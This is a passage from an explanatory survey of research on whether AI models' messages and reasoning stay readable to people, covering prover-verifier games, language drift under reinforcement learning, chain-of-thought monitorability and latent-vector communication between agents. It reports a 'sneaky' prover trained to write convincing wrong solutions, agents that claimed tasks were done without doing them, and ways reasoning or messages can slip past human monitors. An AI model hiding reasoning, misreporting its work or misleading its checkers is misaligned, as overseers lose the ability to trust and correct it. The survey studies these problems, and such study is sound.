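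The experiments fit this explanation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues instead suspect that this happened because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Training also failed when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and one solution from that run answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars".

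### What people could check and what it cost

For the main human test, 75 people judged solutions from several stages of training. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people checked its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

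No people took part in the training, so the benefit must have carried over from the small verifier to human readers. Both models had first been trained on human-written mathematics, which probably helped. The verifier already read ordinary solutions much as people do, and the sneaky prover kept testing the verifier for weaknesses.

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the tax at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the other model.

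The game also produces a model that is good at writing misleading solutions. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover's only error was to give the result of the division as 3.25, which it rounded up to four gallons, for a cost of $100 each.

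In a pilot with ten people, participants' accuracy in judging sneaky solutions fell from round to round. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The pilot also included a version of the game in which the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the frozen verifier. People did not get significantly better at checking its solutions. Despite the pilot's flaws, this suggests that a frozen verifier isn't enough without also rewarding correct answers.

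### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose partly because the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it to a reader. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator has to rewrite the solver's solution convincingly while keeping its answer, and a sneaky translator writes arguments for wrong answers. The verifier is again a smaller model trained in alternating rounds. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

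| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it was almost bound to match the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because the prover in that game had to write a checkable solution without first reasoning in private. Kim and Lee say this may also have contributed to its low score. They did not test whether people could read the translator's solutions, but they observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured.

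The translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. The reward partly offsets this by penalising especially convincing arguments for wrong answers. Even a clear and correct translation is a justification written afterwards, and the solver may have reached its answer in some other way. Translations are therefore more useful for checking whether an answer is right than for finding out what the solver was doing.

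### Models that teach a frozen student

A verifier only judges what it reads, but in other recent work the frozen model has to use the message to do a task, as the learner did in the rectangle game.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave the teacher both a problem and its solution and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. A frozen student then read the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depended on how probable the student found the solution. With this reward alone, the teacher could simply repeat the solution in its explanation. The researchers therefore subtracted a second term:

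$$r=r_{\text{solution}}-\lambda\,r_{\text{surprise}}$$

The second term compares the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation with those of the student, which has seen the problem but not the solution. Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the teacher, knowing the solution, gives one a probability of 0.9. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.6, the divergence is 0.23. If the student gives it 0.01, the divergence is 3.82. The teacher therefore loses reward for any step that would look like a leap to someone who didn't know the answer.

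This term serves a similar purpose to the fluency terms in the prompt searches. The same frozen student scores both whether the explanation works and whether it reads naturally.

The explanations also helped other students. A model with seven billion weights, trained on about 17,000 of them, averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science. The same model averaged 46.6% when trained instead on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the teacher. The explanations also helped a student more than four times the teacher's size. All these students came from the same Qwen family as the frozen one.

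Cetin and colleagues also compared examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the teacher's explanations. Some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning relied on a calculator or included jokes, while the teacher's explanations kept to the problem and sometimes added a new check. When the two terms of the reward were out of balance, explanations could become repetitive or far too long. These examples suggest the second term helped keep the text readable, but students' test scores don't measure how well people understand it.

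A proposed next step is to train the teacher and student together. This could weaken the protection, because the student's standard for a natural step would then change along with the teacher's.

### Advice in plain English

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small models to advise larger student models whose weights they could not change. The adviser reads a task and writes a few sentences of advice, the student does the task, and the adviser learns from the student's score.

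In one task, the student wrote reviews for people with different preferences, which the adviser had to learn from the rewards. For a person who wanted ten-word reviews, the adviser recommended 500–600 words before training. After training, it recommended a "brief, no-nonsense review" of about 8–10 words and gave an example. In a programming task, the adviser moved from a long general plan to a single command that would find the relevant code. In both tasks, the advice became more specific and stayed in plain English.

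The researchers then gave the advice to models that were not used in the training. The table shows the results without and with the adviser. Higher values are better for the tax and translation tasks, and fewer steps are better for the programming task.

| Task | Student used in training | Different student |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
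| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a human translation | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Programming, average number of steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

Asawa and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the advice is interpretable. Transfer alone is weak evidence that humans can understand the advice, because the gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found also worked on other models. The examples are more persuasive, but Asawa and colleagues did not test whether people could follow the advice or do the tasks better with it.

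They also note that the advice works best for the student used in training. When GPT-5 replaced the original student, the reviews matched the preferred lengths less closely. Advice can be fluent and still depend on one student's habits. If a student always wrote 10% more than requested, for instance, an adviser could learn to ask for 910 words to get about 1,000. A person who followed that advice exactly would write too little. This would be a mild form of pragmatic drift, and a person who read only the advice would not notice it.

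Later work has kept the frozen student and ordinary language. *AdviSD* (2026) trains an adviser that can also abstain. In one recorded task, it made recommendations on six of the student's 13 responses and abstained on the other seven. Advisers like these start as language models instructed to write advice, which is a much better starting point than searching through strings of tokens. The evidence so far doesn't show how much of the advice's readability comes from that starting point and how much from the frozen student.

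### A model that writes for itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then uses this text to produce the answer, so it is both the writer and the reader of its own message. Training that rewards only the answer adjusts both roles together, as in joint training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse what this permits.

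RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result. Let $x$ be a problem, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer. For a model $\pi$, the expected reward is

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

The first factor describes how the model writes, and the second describes how it reads. As in the signalling game with lanterns, swapping two messages changes nothing if the reader swaps their meanings too. The two roles share the same weights here, which may make some swaps harder to learn, but the reward doesn't prevent them.

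Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between the model and human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Drift is zero if the model writes every text exactly as often as people would, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what people write. Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists and gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

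The first theorem is that a reward for final answers sets no upper limit on drift. This is because the original model can be mixed with one that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the second model's share of the mixture increases, the reward never falls, but the drift grows without limit.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, can move the model only a limited distance from human language. This holds if training never moves the model further from the examples, because the examples stay at a fixed distance from human language. The limit may be high if the examples are very unlike human language.

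Both theorems describe what training allows, but they don't show that reinforcement learning will find a strange code. Earlier research suggests that it usually reaches solutions close to the original model. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift occurs mainly on new kinds of task, where the model has to find new behaviour. If the model can already do the task, training only has to bring out existing skills, a process researchers call sharpening.

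### Three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by imitation and five times by reinforcement learning, with a different random seed each time.

They measured drift by how well other models could follow the reasoning. In the first test, similar to one by Roytburg and colleagues, three small models trained to follow instructions received the first 0% to 90% of a solution, in steps of 10%, without the problem, and guessed which answer the writer would give. In the second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model, trained the same way.

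The last two columns of the table compare the two kinds of training across all portions of text. A negative number means readers guessed worse after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
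| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than imitation did, but not Qwen's. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Either its first or its last answer was correct 61% of the time, but it often went on to invent further problems and answer those too. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering the original problem. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure, so they had to learn much more.

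The drift was mild. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23", which has the right answer but the subtraction backwards. In another, it wrote "the cost of the dog" to mean the price of grooming the dog. A person can still follow both, but can't always follow the reasoning of commercial models.

Sullivan and Koller checked that the reasoning affected the models' answers. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, its original answer became less probable in every run. They also compared versions of each model with similar accuracy, because poor reasoning could be hard to follow even in perfect English. The differences for Llama and Gemma remained.

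Still, the experiment compares two kinds of training, and the researchers don't report how readable the models were before either one. Part of the difference may come from imitation making the reasoning clearer, rather than reinforcement learning making it stranger. There were only three models, so other differences between Qwen and the rest could also explain the result. The readers were all small language models, and no people took part.

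The last column suggests that separate runs developed different habits. The Llama runs understood each other less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and so did the Gemma runs. This resembles the failure of the *Hanabi* agents with separately trained partners. But one would expect the runs to understand each other after imitation, because they all learned from the same examples. Understanding also fell less between sibling runs than it did for outside readers, which may mean that the siblings shared some of their new habits.

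### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem is stronger, stating that for every limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by the definition above. Any model with finite drift therefore gets less than the maximum reward and could get more by drifting further.

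Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving models this way. But the drift in the theorem need not be in the reasoning at all. It can be split into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of the drift comes from the reasoning, and the second comes from the answers that follow it. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model reasons exactly as they do. The first part is then zero. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, the second part is 0.14. At 99.9% it is 0.37, and at 99.9999% it is 1.06. The drift becomes infinite at 100%, as the theorem requires, but a small amount is enough for almost perfect accuracy without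 any change in the reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers and that they don't know how steep the trade-off is. They reply that if a model kept writing the usual mistaken reasoning for problems that people tend to get wrong, but followed it with correct answers, the words would have taken on a new meaning.

That is true, but the model could write the reasoning of the few people who succeed. Suppose one person in 100 writes a clear, valid proof and the others write flawed ones. A model that writes the valid proof 99% of the time has a drift of about 4.5. A model that writes like people half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of only about 0.7. The more readable model has drifted much further by this definition, so limiting drift is not the same as requiring readability. Even a proof that no person has found can be written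 in ordinary mathematical language.

Sullivan and Koller note that the experiment with three models did not test the third theorem. They point to DeepSeek's report that a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. The legibility tax is also evidence that making output more readable can reduce performance. But when Lee and colleagues rewarded their translation agents for staying close to English, the agents did better at their task. Whether readability reduces performance, and by how much, has to be measured for each task and method.

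### Vocabularies shaped by people and models

A person can also be one of the two partners that adapt. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The model, Llama 3 70B, adapted through its prompt while its weights stayed fixed. The prompt listed words and their meanings, and each new word the model produced for a picture replaced the old one.

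The 27 possible pictures showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes in one of three colours. Each partner first learned nonsense words such as "watopo" for 15 of the pictures. The words had no system, so no part of a word stood for a colour or a shape. The partners then played four rounds of a referential game in which one typed a word and the other picked the target out of four pictures. They could change the words as they played.

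Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the last. They quickly replaced most of the original words, and some used repetition to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Pairs of models converged on shared words in the first round and then stopped improving. They often used one word for several pictures, and 62% of their words were distinct, compared with 84% for people. Their words were also longer.

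Mixed pairs succeeded 66% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but by the end they succeeded less often than the other pairs. Their vocabularies were more like people's than models' in the length and variety of the words and in how freely the parts could change order. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. The researchers had told everyone that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 people who played with the model believed it.

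When a code has to work for a person during training, the pair loses its reward if the code becomes unreadable to that person. Training with a person is a stronger safeguard than training with a frozen imitation of one, because the person can respond to habits that never occurred in any training data. However, "human-like" here refers to measurable features of the words. The researchers did not ask newcomers to read the vocabularies, and someone who hadn't played would still have to learn what "pufe" meant.

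## Observations of deployed models and agent teams

Researchers can tell from records of a released model's writing that unreadable text occurs, but they can seldom tell which part of training caused it. A company that releases a new model has usually changed many things since the last one, including the training text, the architecture and the rewards. In an experiment, researchers can change one part of the training and compare the results.

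*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible reasons a chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. A grader may see the chain of thought by accident, or the model may do part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, habits rewarded in the answer can also spread to the reasoning. The paper proposes another cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. Several of these causes could explain the same odd passage.

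A decline can still be worth detecting even if nobody can isolate its cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each. If several indicators raise a warning, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

Outsiders often can't see a deployed model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Claude models left the reasoning out by default. A clear summary is little evidence that the original was clear. Researchers need special access from the developer to study the original text.

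### Passages that people could not read

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The cause is easier to narrow down here than in most observations, because there was no imitation stage that could have produced these problems.

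DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages reduced performance somewhat, so mixed-language reasoning was evidently useful, or at least easy for training to reach. The words may still have had their ordinary meanings. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is drift, since bilingual people also switch languages. Someone who knew both English and Chinese might be able to follow every step, including those an English-only reader would miss.

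Other passages are hard to understand in any language. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that leading models sometimes wrote seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing those passages considerably lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was useful to the models and therefore legible to them.

The drop in performance is good evidence that the passages were useful, but weaker evidence that the models read them as a code. A model does some computation for every token it writes, so even meaningless filler might help. Deleting a passage also leaves the model with an unusual text to continue, which might itself lower performance. Replacing a passage with text of similar length from another problem, as Sullivan and Koller did with their small models, would help show whether the particular words matter.

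METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar text while testing OpenAI's GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment in which stray quotation marks appear among phrases such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". The next readable line is "Now final code steps". A person can guess that the model was about to write code, but not what it had just worked out. The odd phrases may have been shorthand, or may have had no effect on the code.

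Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain about a milder problem, which some call "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give an example from an online Claudish-to-English translator, which turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Other users tell the models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English with a standard vocabulary.

In the Claudish sentence, "land" is programmers' jargon for adding a change to a shared body of code. A programmer could probably understand the sentence without help. It is awkward and repetitive, but its words keep meanings that some people already know, unlike "punk" in the translation game. One example from a translation tool isn't enough to tell how often the models write this way.

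Sullivan and Koller extend their explanation, reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, to commercial models. They did not control how those models were trained, so their experiment can't rule out other causes. Claudish, for example, could come from the technical writing that the model learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model can also become harder to monitor by solving more of a problem before it writes, even if nothing it writes looks strange. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some architectural changes to stronger reasoning without a chain of thought. It also links reinforcement learning and model-generated training data to greater control over what the chain of thought contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability,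 but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use.

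In September 2026, safety researchers said that a released model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) called on all leading developers to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as pretraining improves.

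In Emmons and colleagues' terms, this is a loss of coverage rather than legibility. Rewarding fluent English would not restore the missing steps, and neither would using a frozen reader that could already do its task without them.

### How companies train teams of agents

Many AI products now divide a task among several language-model agents. An orchestrator agent plans the work and creates subagents to do parts of it. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a subagent by its role description, model, permitted tools, and local context or subtask prompt. The subagents can work at the same time and report their results to the orchestrator. The orchestrator is therefore the teacher when it writes instructions and the learner when it reads the reports.

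Most teams of AI agents exchange messages in natural language (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*). Developers can build such a team without training the agents together, by giving copies of an existing model different instructions and relying on the English that the model already knows.

Some developers train the team as well. The Chinese company Moonshot describes its method in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of its models. During this stage, the subagents are frozen and only the orchestrator learns. Moonshot calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update to the orchestrator's weights $\theta$ would follow

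$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[R\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

$R$ is the reward for the whole task, $a_t$ is a token that the orchestrator writes, and $h_t$ is everything it has read or written up to that point. The subagents' reports are part of $h_t$, but the sum does not include their tokens. Training therefore changes how the orchestrator responds to reports without changing how the subagents write them.

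Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is that credit is hard to assign. Suppose three subagents each look up a figure, one gets it wrong, and the orchestrator notices the mistake and still produces the right answer. If all the agents shared the reward, training would reinforce the mistake along with the good work. The other is that training all the agents together can be unstable. An instruction that works well in one round may fail in the next because the subagent that reads it has changed.

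Both are engineering reasons, whereas in the 2017 work on negotiation agents, one partner was frozen to keep the language human. The effect on readability may still be similar. The subagents cannot develop a private code with the orchestrator during this stage, so their reports should stay about as readable as before.

The orchestrator's instructions are less protected against becoming hard for people to read. The orchestrator is trained as a best response to frozen subagents, so training could favour phrases that happen to work on them. The subagents are earlier versions of the same model, so they may understand the orchestrator's habits better than people do. But the orchestrator could already write clear instructions before this training, and the advisers trained by Asawa and colleagues kept to plain English from a similar start. Measuring how much the instructions changed would require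 records from before and after training.

The subagents are also frozen only within one stage. If a developer later made new subagents from the trained model and repeated the process, the two roles could gradually adapt to each other, as in the alternating rounds of the prover-verifier game.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial case in its collection that explicitly discloses reinforcement learning of the orchestrator. For Codex, OpenAI's system of parallel programming agents, the survey relies on product descriptions and does not claim that any training objective for the team is public. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether the agents in a commercial team were trained together, trained separately or just given different prompts.

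*AgentJet* (2026) is a framework for training several language-model agents at once. It includes experiments with Werewolves, a game of hidden roles, in which the players either share one set of weights or have separate ones. If all the players share weights during training, an update to one changes the others too, so freezing a partner requires a separate copy of the model.

Larger agent teams take longer to inspect, even when every message is in English. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to its announcement. At 30 seconds a step, a person would need 12.5 hours to read a record of 1,500 steps. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to the survey of orchestration traces. At the same speed, reading 4,000 steps would take more than 33 hours, so routine inspection has to rely largely on other software.

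Clear messages can also be false. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Cemri and colleagues in which agents often described a task as finished without taking the necessary action. An inspector who read only the messages would understand them but be wrong about what happened.

### Messages made of internal vectors

Agents can exchange unreadable messages without new training. Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose work Sullivan and Koller describe, prompted models to compress text into a form that people could not read but models could still use. Other systems skip text and pass one model's internal vectors directly to another.

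Zhou and colleagues argue that agents lose information when they turn these vectors into words. Many internal states can lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's exact state, and errors can build up over several exchanges. But a receiver rarely needs the whole state. The message "The test failed on line 40" omits almost everything in the sender's vectors, yet it may be enough for another agent to know exactly where to look.

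A vector can nominally carry far more information than a token. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen works on the subject, notes that one token can carry at most $\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. That is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, while a vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits. However, the vector's bits do not necessarily all carry useful information, and a message can contain many tokens. At this vocabulary size, 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits.

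The methods differ in which vectors they pass on.

| What the sender passes | What it contains | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | The vectors that represent tokens before the first layer | A compatible set of embeddings |
| Hidden states | A layer's output for a token, including the influence of the surrounding text | A similar or aligned model |
| Key-value cache | Stored results of attention for every token at every layer | A similar or aligned model |

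CIPHER, one of the methods in Liu's survey, uses embeddings. Normally a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. CIPHER instead sends the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted according to the model's output. If $p(v)$ is the weight of token $v$ and $e_v$ its embedding, the message is

$$\bar e=\sum_v p(v)\,e_v.$$

Suppose the embedding for "yes" is (1, 0) and the one for "no" is (0, 1). A sender that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% would usually write "yes". With CIPHER it sends (0.6, 0.4), which also conveys the 40% probability of "no". But if "maybe" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), an even split between "yes" and "no" produces the same message as a 100% probability of "maybe". Real vocabularies contain far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different mixtures produce the same vector. Even with a full list of embeddings,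 a person could not always tell which words the sender had mixed.

Passing a key-value cache transfers much more. It works as follows:

1. The sender reads some material. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and the value holds what they take from it.
2. The system copies these keys and values to the receiver in place of a written message.
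3. The receiver continues as if it had read the sender's material itself.

When one model sends text to another, the sender has to write the message one token at a time and the receiver has to process it again. Liu estimates that the two steps together take roughly twice as much work as writing the message alone. Transferring a cache instead can avoid part of this work on both sides, and it keeps details that a short summary might omit.

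The cache can be large, though. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, 1,000 tokens produce 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 1,000 numbers, or about 262 million. At two bytes per number, that is 524 megabytes, while the text takes up only a few kilobytes. Whether the transfer is faster depends on the connection between the agents and on how much text it replaces.

The studies use different models, hardware, text lengths and definitions of delay, so no single figure describes the gain in speed or accuracy. Liu treats each result as evidence only within its own study. According to the survey, vectors are likely to work best when the agents are closely linked, have compatible internal representations and need to respond quickly.

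Some of these methods require no training, so the unreadability comes from the way a single model learns, not from two agents adapting to each other. During pretraining, all the layers of a language model change together, and the loss depends on the model's next-token predictions, so earlier layers can represent information in any way that later layers can use. In effect, joint training produces a private code between the layers before a second agent exists.

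An argument like the one about relabelling lantern signals applies to a model's internal vectors. If someone reordered the numbers in every vector and rearranged the weights to match, the model would produce the same text. A person therefore can't know in advance what the number in a given position means. A second copy of the model can use the vector immediately because it has the same later layers. Freezing both agents therefore preserves the code but doesn't make it any easier for people to read.

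When the models differ, the system may need a component that converts one model's vectors into the other's. Training this component with both models frozen would still be a form of best-response training, but the component would learn to suit the receiving model's internal code, which human readers don't share.

According to Liu, the field has settled on the view that agents should use natural language where people need to oversee the result and vectors for intermediate messages. People could then read the final answers and justifications, but not the exchanges that led to them. A system could also keep a written log of each exchange, but if the receiving agent acted on the vectors, the log might leave out whatever influenced its decision.

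## Tests of whether an unfamiliar code can be inspected

When agents exchange symbols or vectors that nobody can read, an inspector has to work out the code from outside. Lazaridou and Baroni compare this to linguistic fieldwork with an alien race. The inspector doesn't know where one "word" ends and the next begins, and can't assume that a symbol means the same thing twice. The task divides into four questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others:

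1. Does the message affect what the learner does?
2. What does it convey?
3. Does it convey the same thing in new situations?
4. Would an inspector notice a meaning that the words do not show?

### Does the message affect the learner?

A message can match what the teacher sees or does without affecting the learner. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call such a match positive signalling, and they call it positive listening when a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour. Most of the measures they surveyed detected only positive signalling.

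Suppose a teacher and a learner both look out of the window, and sun and rain are equally likely. The teacher sends A for sun and B for rain, and the learner takes an umbrella when it rains. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the message $m$ and the learner's act $a$, it is

$$I=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a)\log_2\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}=2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1\text{ bit},$$

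the highest possible value for two messages. But the learner has looked at the sky and ignores the message. If a researcher replaces A with B on a sunny day, the learner still leaves the umbrella at home.

A message can also affect the learner's action when the mutual information between the two is 0. Suppose only the learner can see a lamp, which is green or red with equal probability. The learner goes left if the message is A and the lamp is green, or if the message is B and the lamp is red. Otherwise it goes right. Over many rounds it goes left half the time after either message, so the mutual information is 0, yet swapping the message in any round would change its direction. Lowe and colleagues therefore measure causal influence within each situation by holding everything else fixed, trying each possible message and recording how the other agent's choice changes.

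In one experiment, two agents saw the same payoff tables, exchanged one symbol each and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. With two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action was 0.20. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The sent symbols could no longer influence the other agent, but their mutual information with the sender's action was still 0.20.

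The match came from the network's design, in which the same inner layers produced both the action and the message. Situations that led to different actions therefore tended to lead to different symbols. With separate networks for the action and the message, the figure fell to 0.03. In the ordinary two-action games, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent 89% of the time.

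Switching the channel off is a poor substitute for this test. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail simply because it is not used to silence, even if the messages contained nothing useful. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) therefore compares three conditions for a language-model agent about to act: the original message, no message, and a neutral placebo in the same format. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies causal tests to agents that exchange internal vectors. The mere presence of a vector may change the receiver's answer, even if the receiver does not use the information the sender put into it.

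### What does the message convey?

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) study "neuralese", their name for the vectors that jointly trained agents exchange. They treat a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. An agent might send its exact position or only announce that it is entering the junction, and the vectors alone don't show which.

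Let $x_a$ be what the sender sees and $x_b$ what the listener sees. A message $z$ produces the belief $\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)$. For a machine message $z_r$, the method looks for the human phrase $z_h$ that minimises

$$q(z_r,z_h)=\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z_r,x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z_h,x_b)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a vector means that the sender's car is in the north with probability 0.8 and in the south with probability 0.2. The phrase "at the top" implies probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while "going" implies 0.5 and 0.5. The method chooses "at the top" because its divergence is smaller, at 0.007 compared with 0.193 for "going". A method that picked the phrase people use most often in the same situations might choose "going", because people say it everywhere.

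A translation that gives the listener the most accurate beliefs can still lead it to act incorrectly. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, the human language can only distinguish shapes with few sides from shapes with many, and the listener has to pull a lever for the shape's size. For a hexagon, "many" gives the more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees the right lever. They choose "many" because they want people to understand what the agent has observed. They also prove that translation lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener acts as well as its beliefs allow, and the divergence is at most $D$. For $D=0.007$, the limit is about 0.12.

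Messages from the driving game proved hard to translate. A simulated human listener, asked which of two situations a message came from, was right 57% of the time with the belief-matching translations and 50% with random phrases, whereas the agents understood their own messages 85% of the time. The translator could choose only from phrases that people had used in nearly 400 recorded games, so it would give a message without a human counterpart the nearest available phrase.

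*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require people to play the game. The agents played a referential game with photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translator learned from a collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, without being told which message went with which caption. Such systems learn partly by back-translation, in which the model translates a message into English and back, and training corrects it when it fails to recover the original.

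A round trip can't detect every mistake. A translator that consistently swapped "giraffe" and "zebra" would still recover each message, just as a relabelled code still earns the full reward. The translator has to rely on patterns in the two collections, such as which things are common and which appear together. If giraffes and zebras have similar patterns, the translator may be unable to tell them apart.

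The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, depending on how similar the pictures in the game were, while messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. These scores are low, but the same approach scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions. On a separate measure of how well a text fits its picture, the translations scored up to 0.19, human captions 0.29 and the untrained baseline 0.15. Some translations named the main objects and then added things that were not in the picture, such as "and a mouse". The translator had learned to write plausible captions, so fluent English is little evidence that a translation matches the message.

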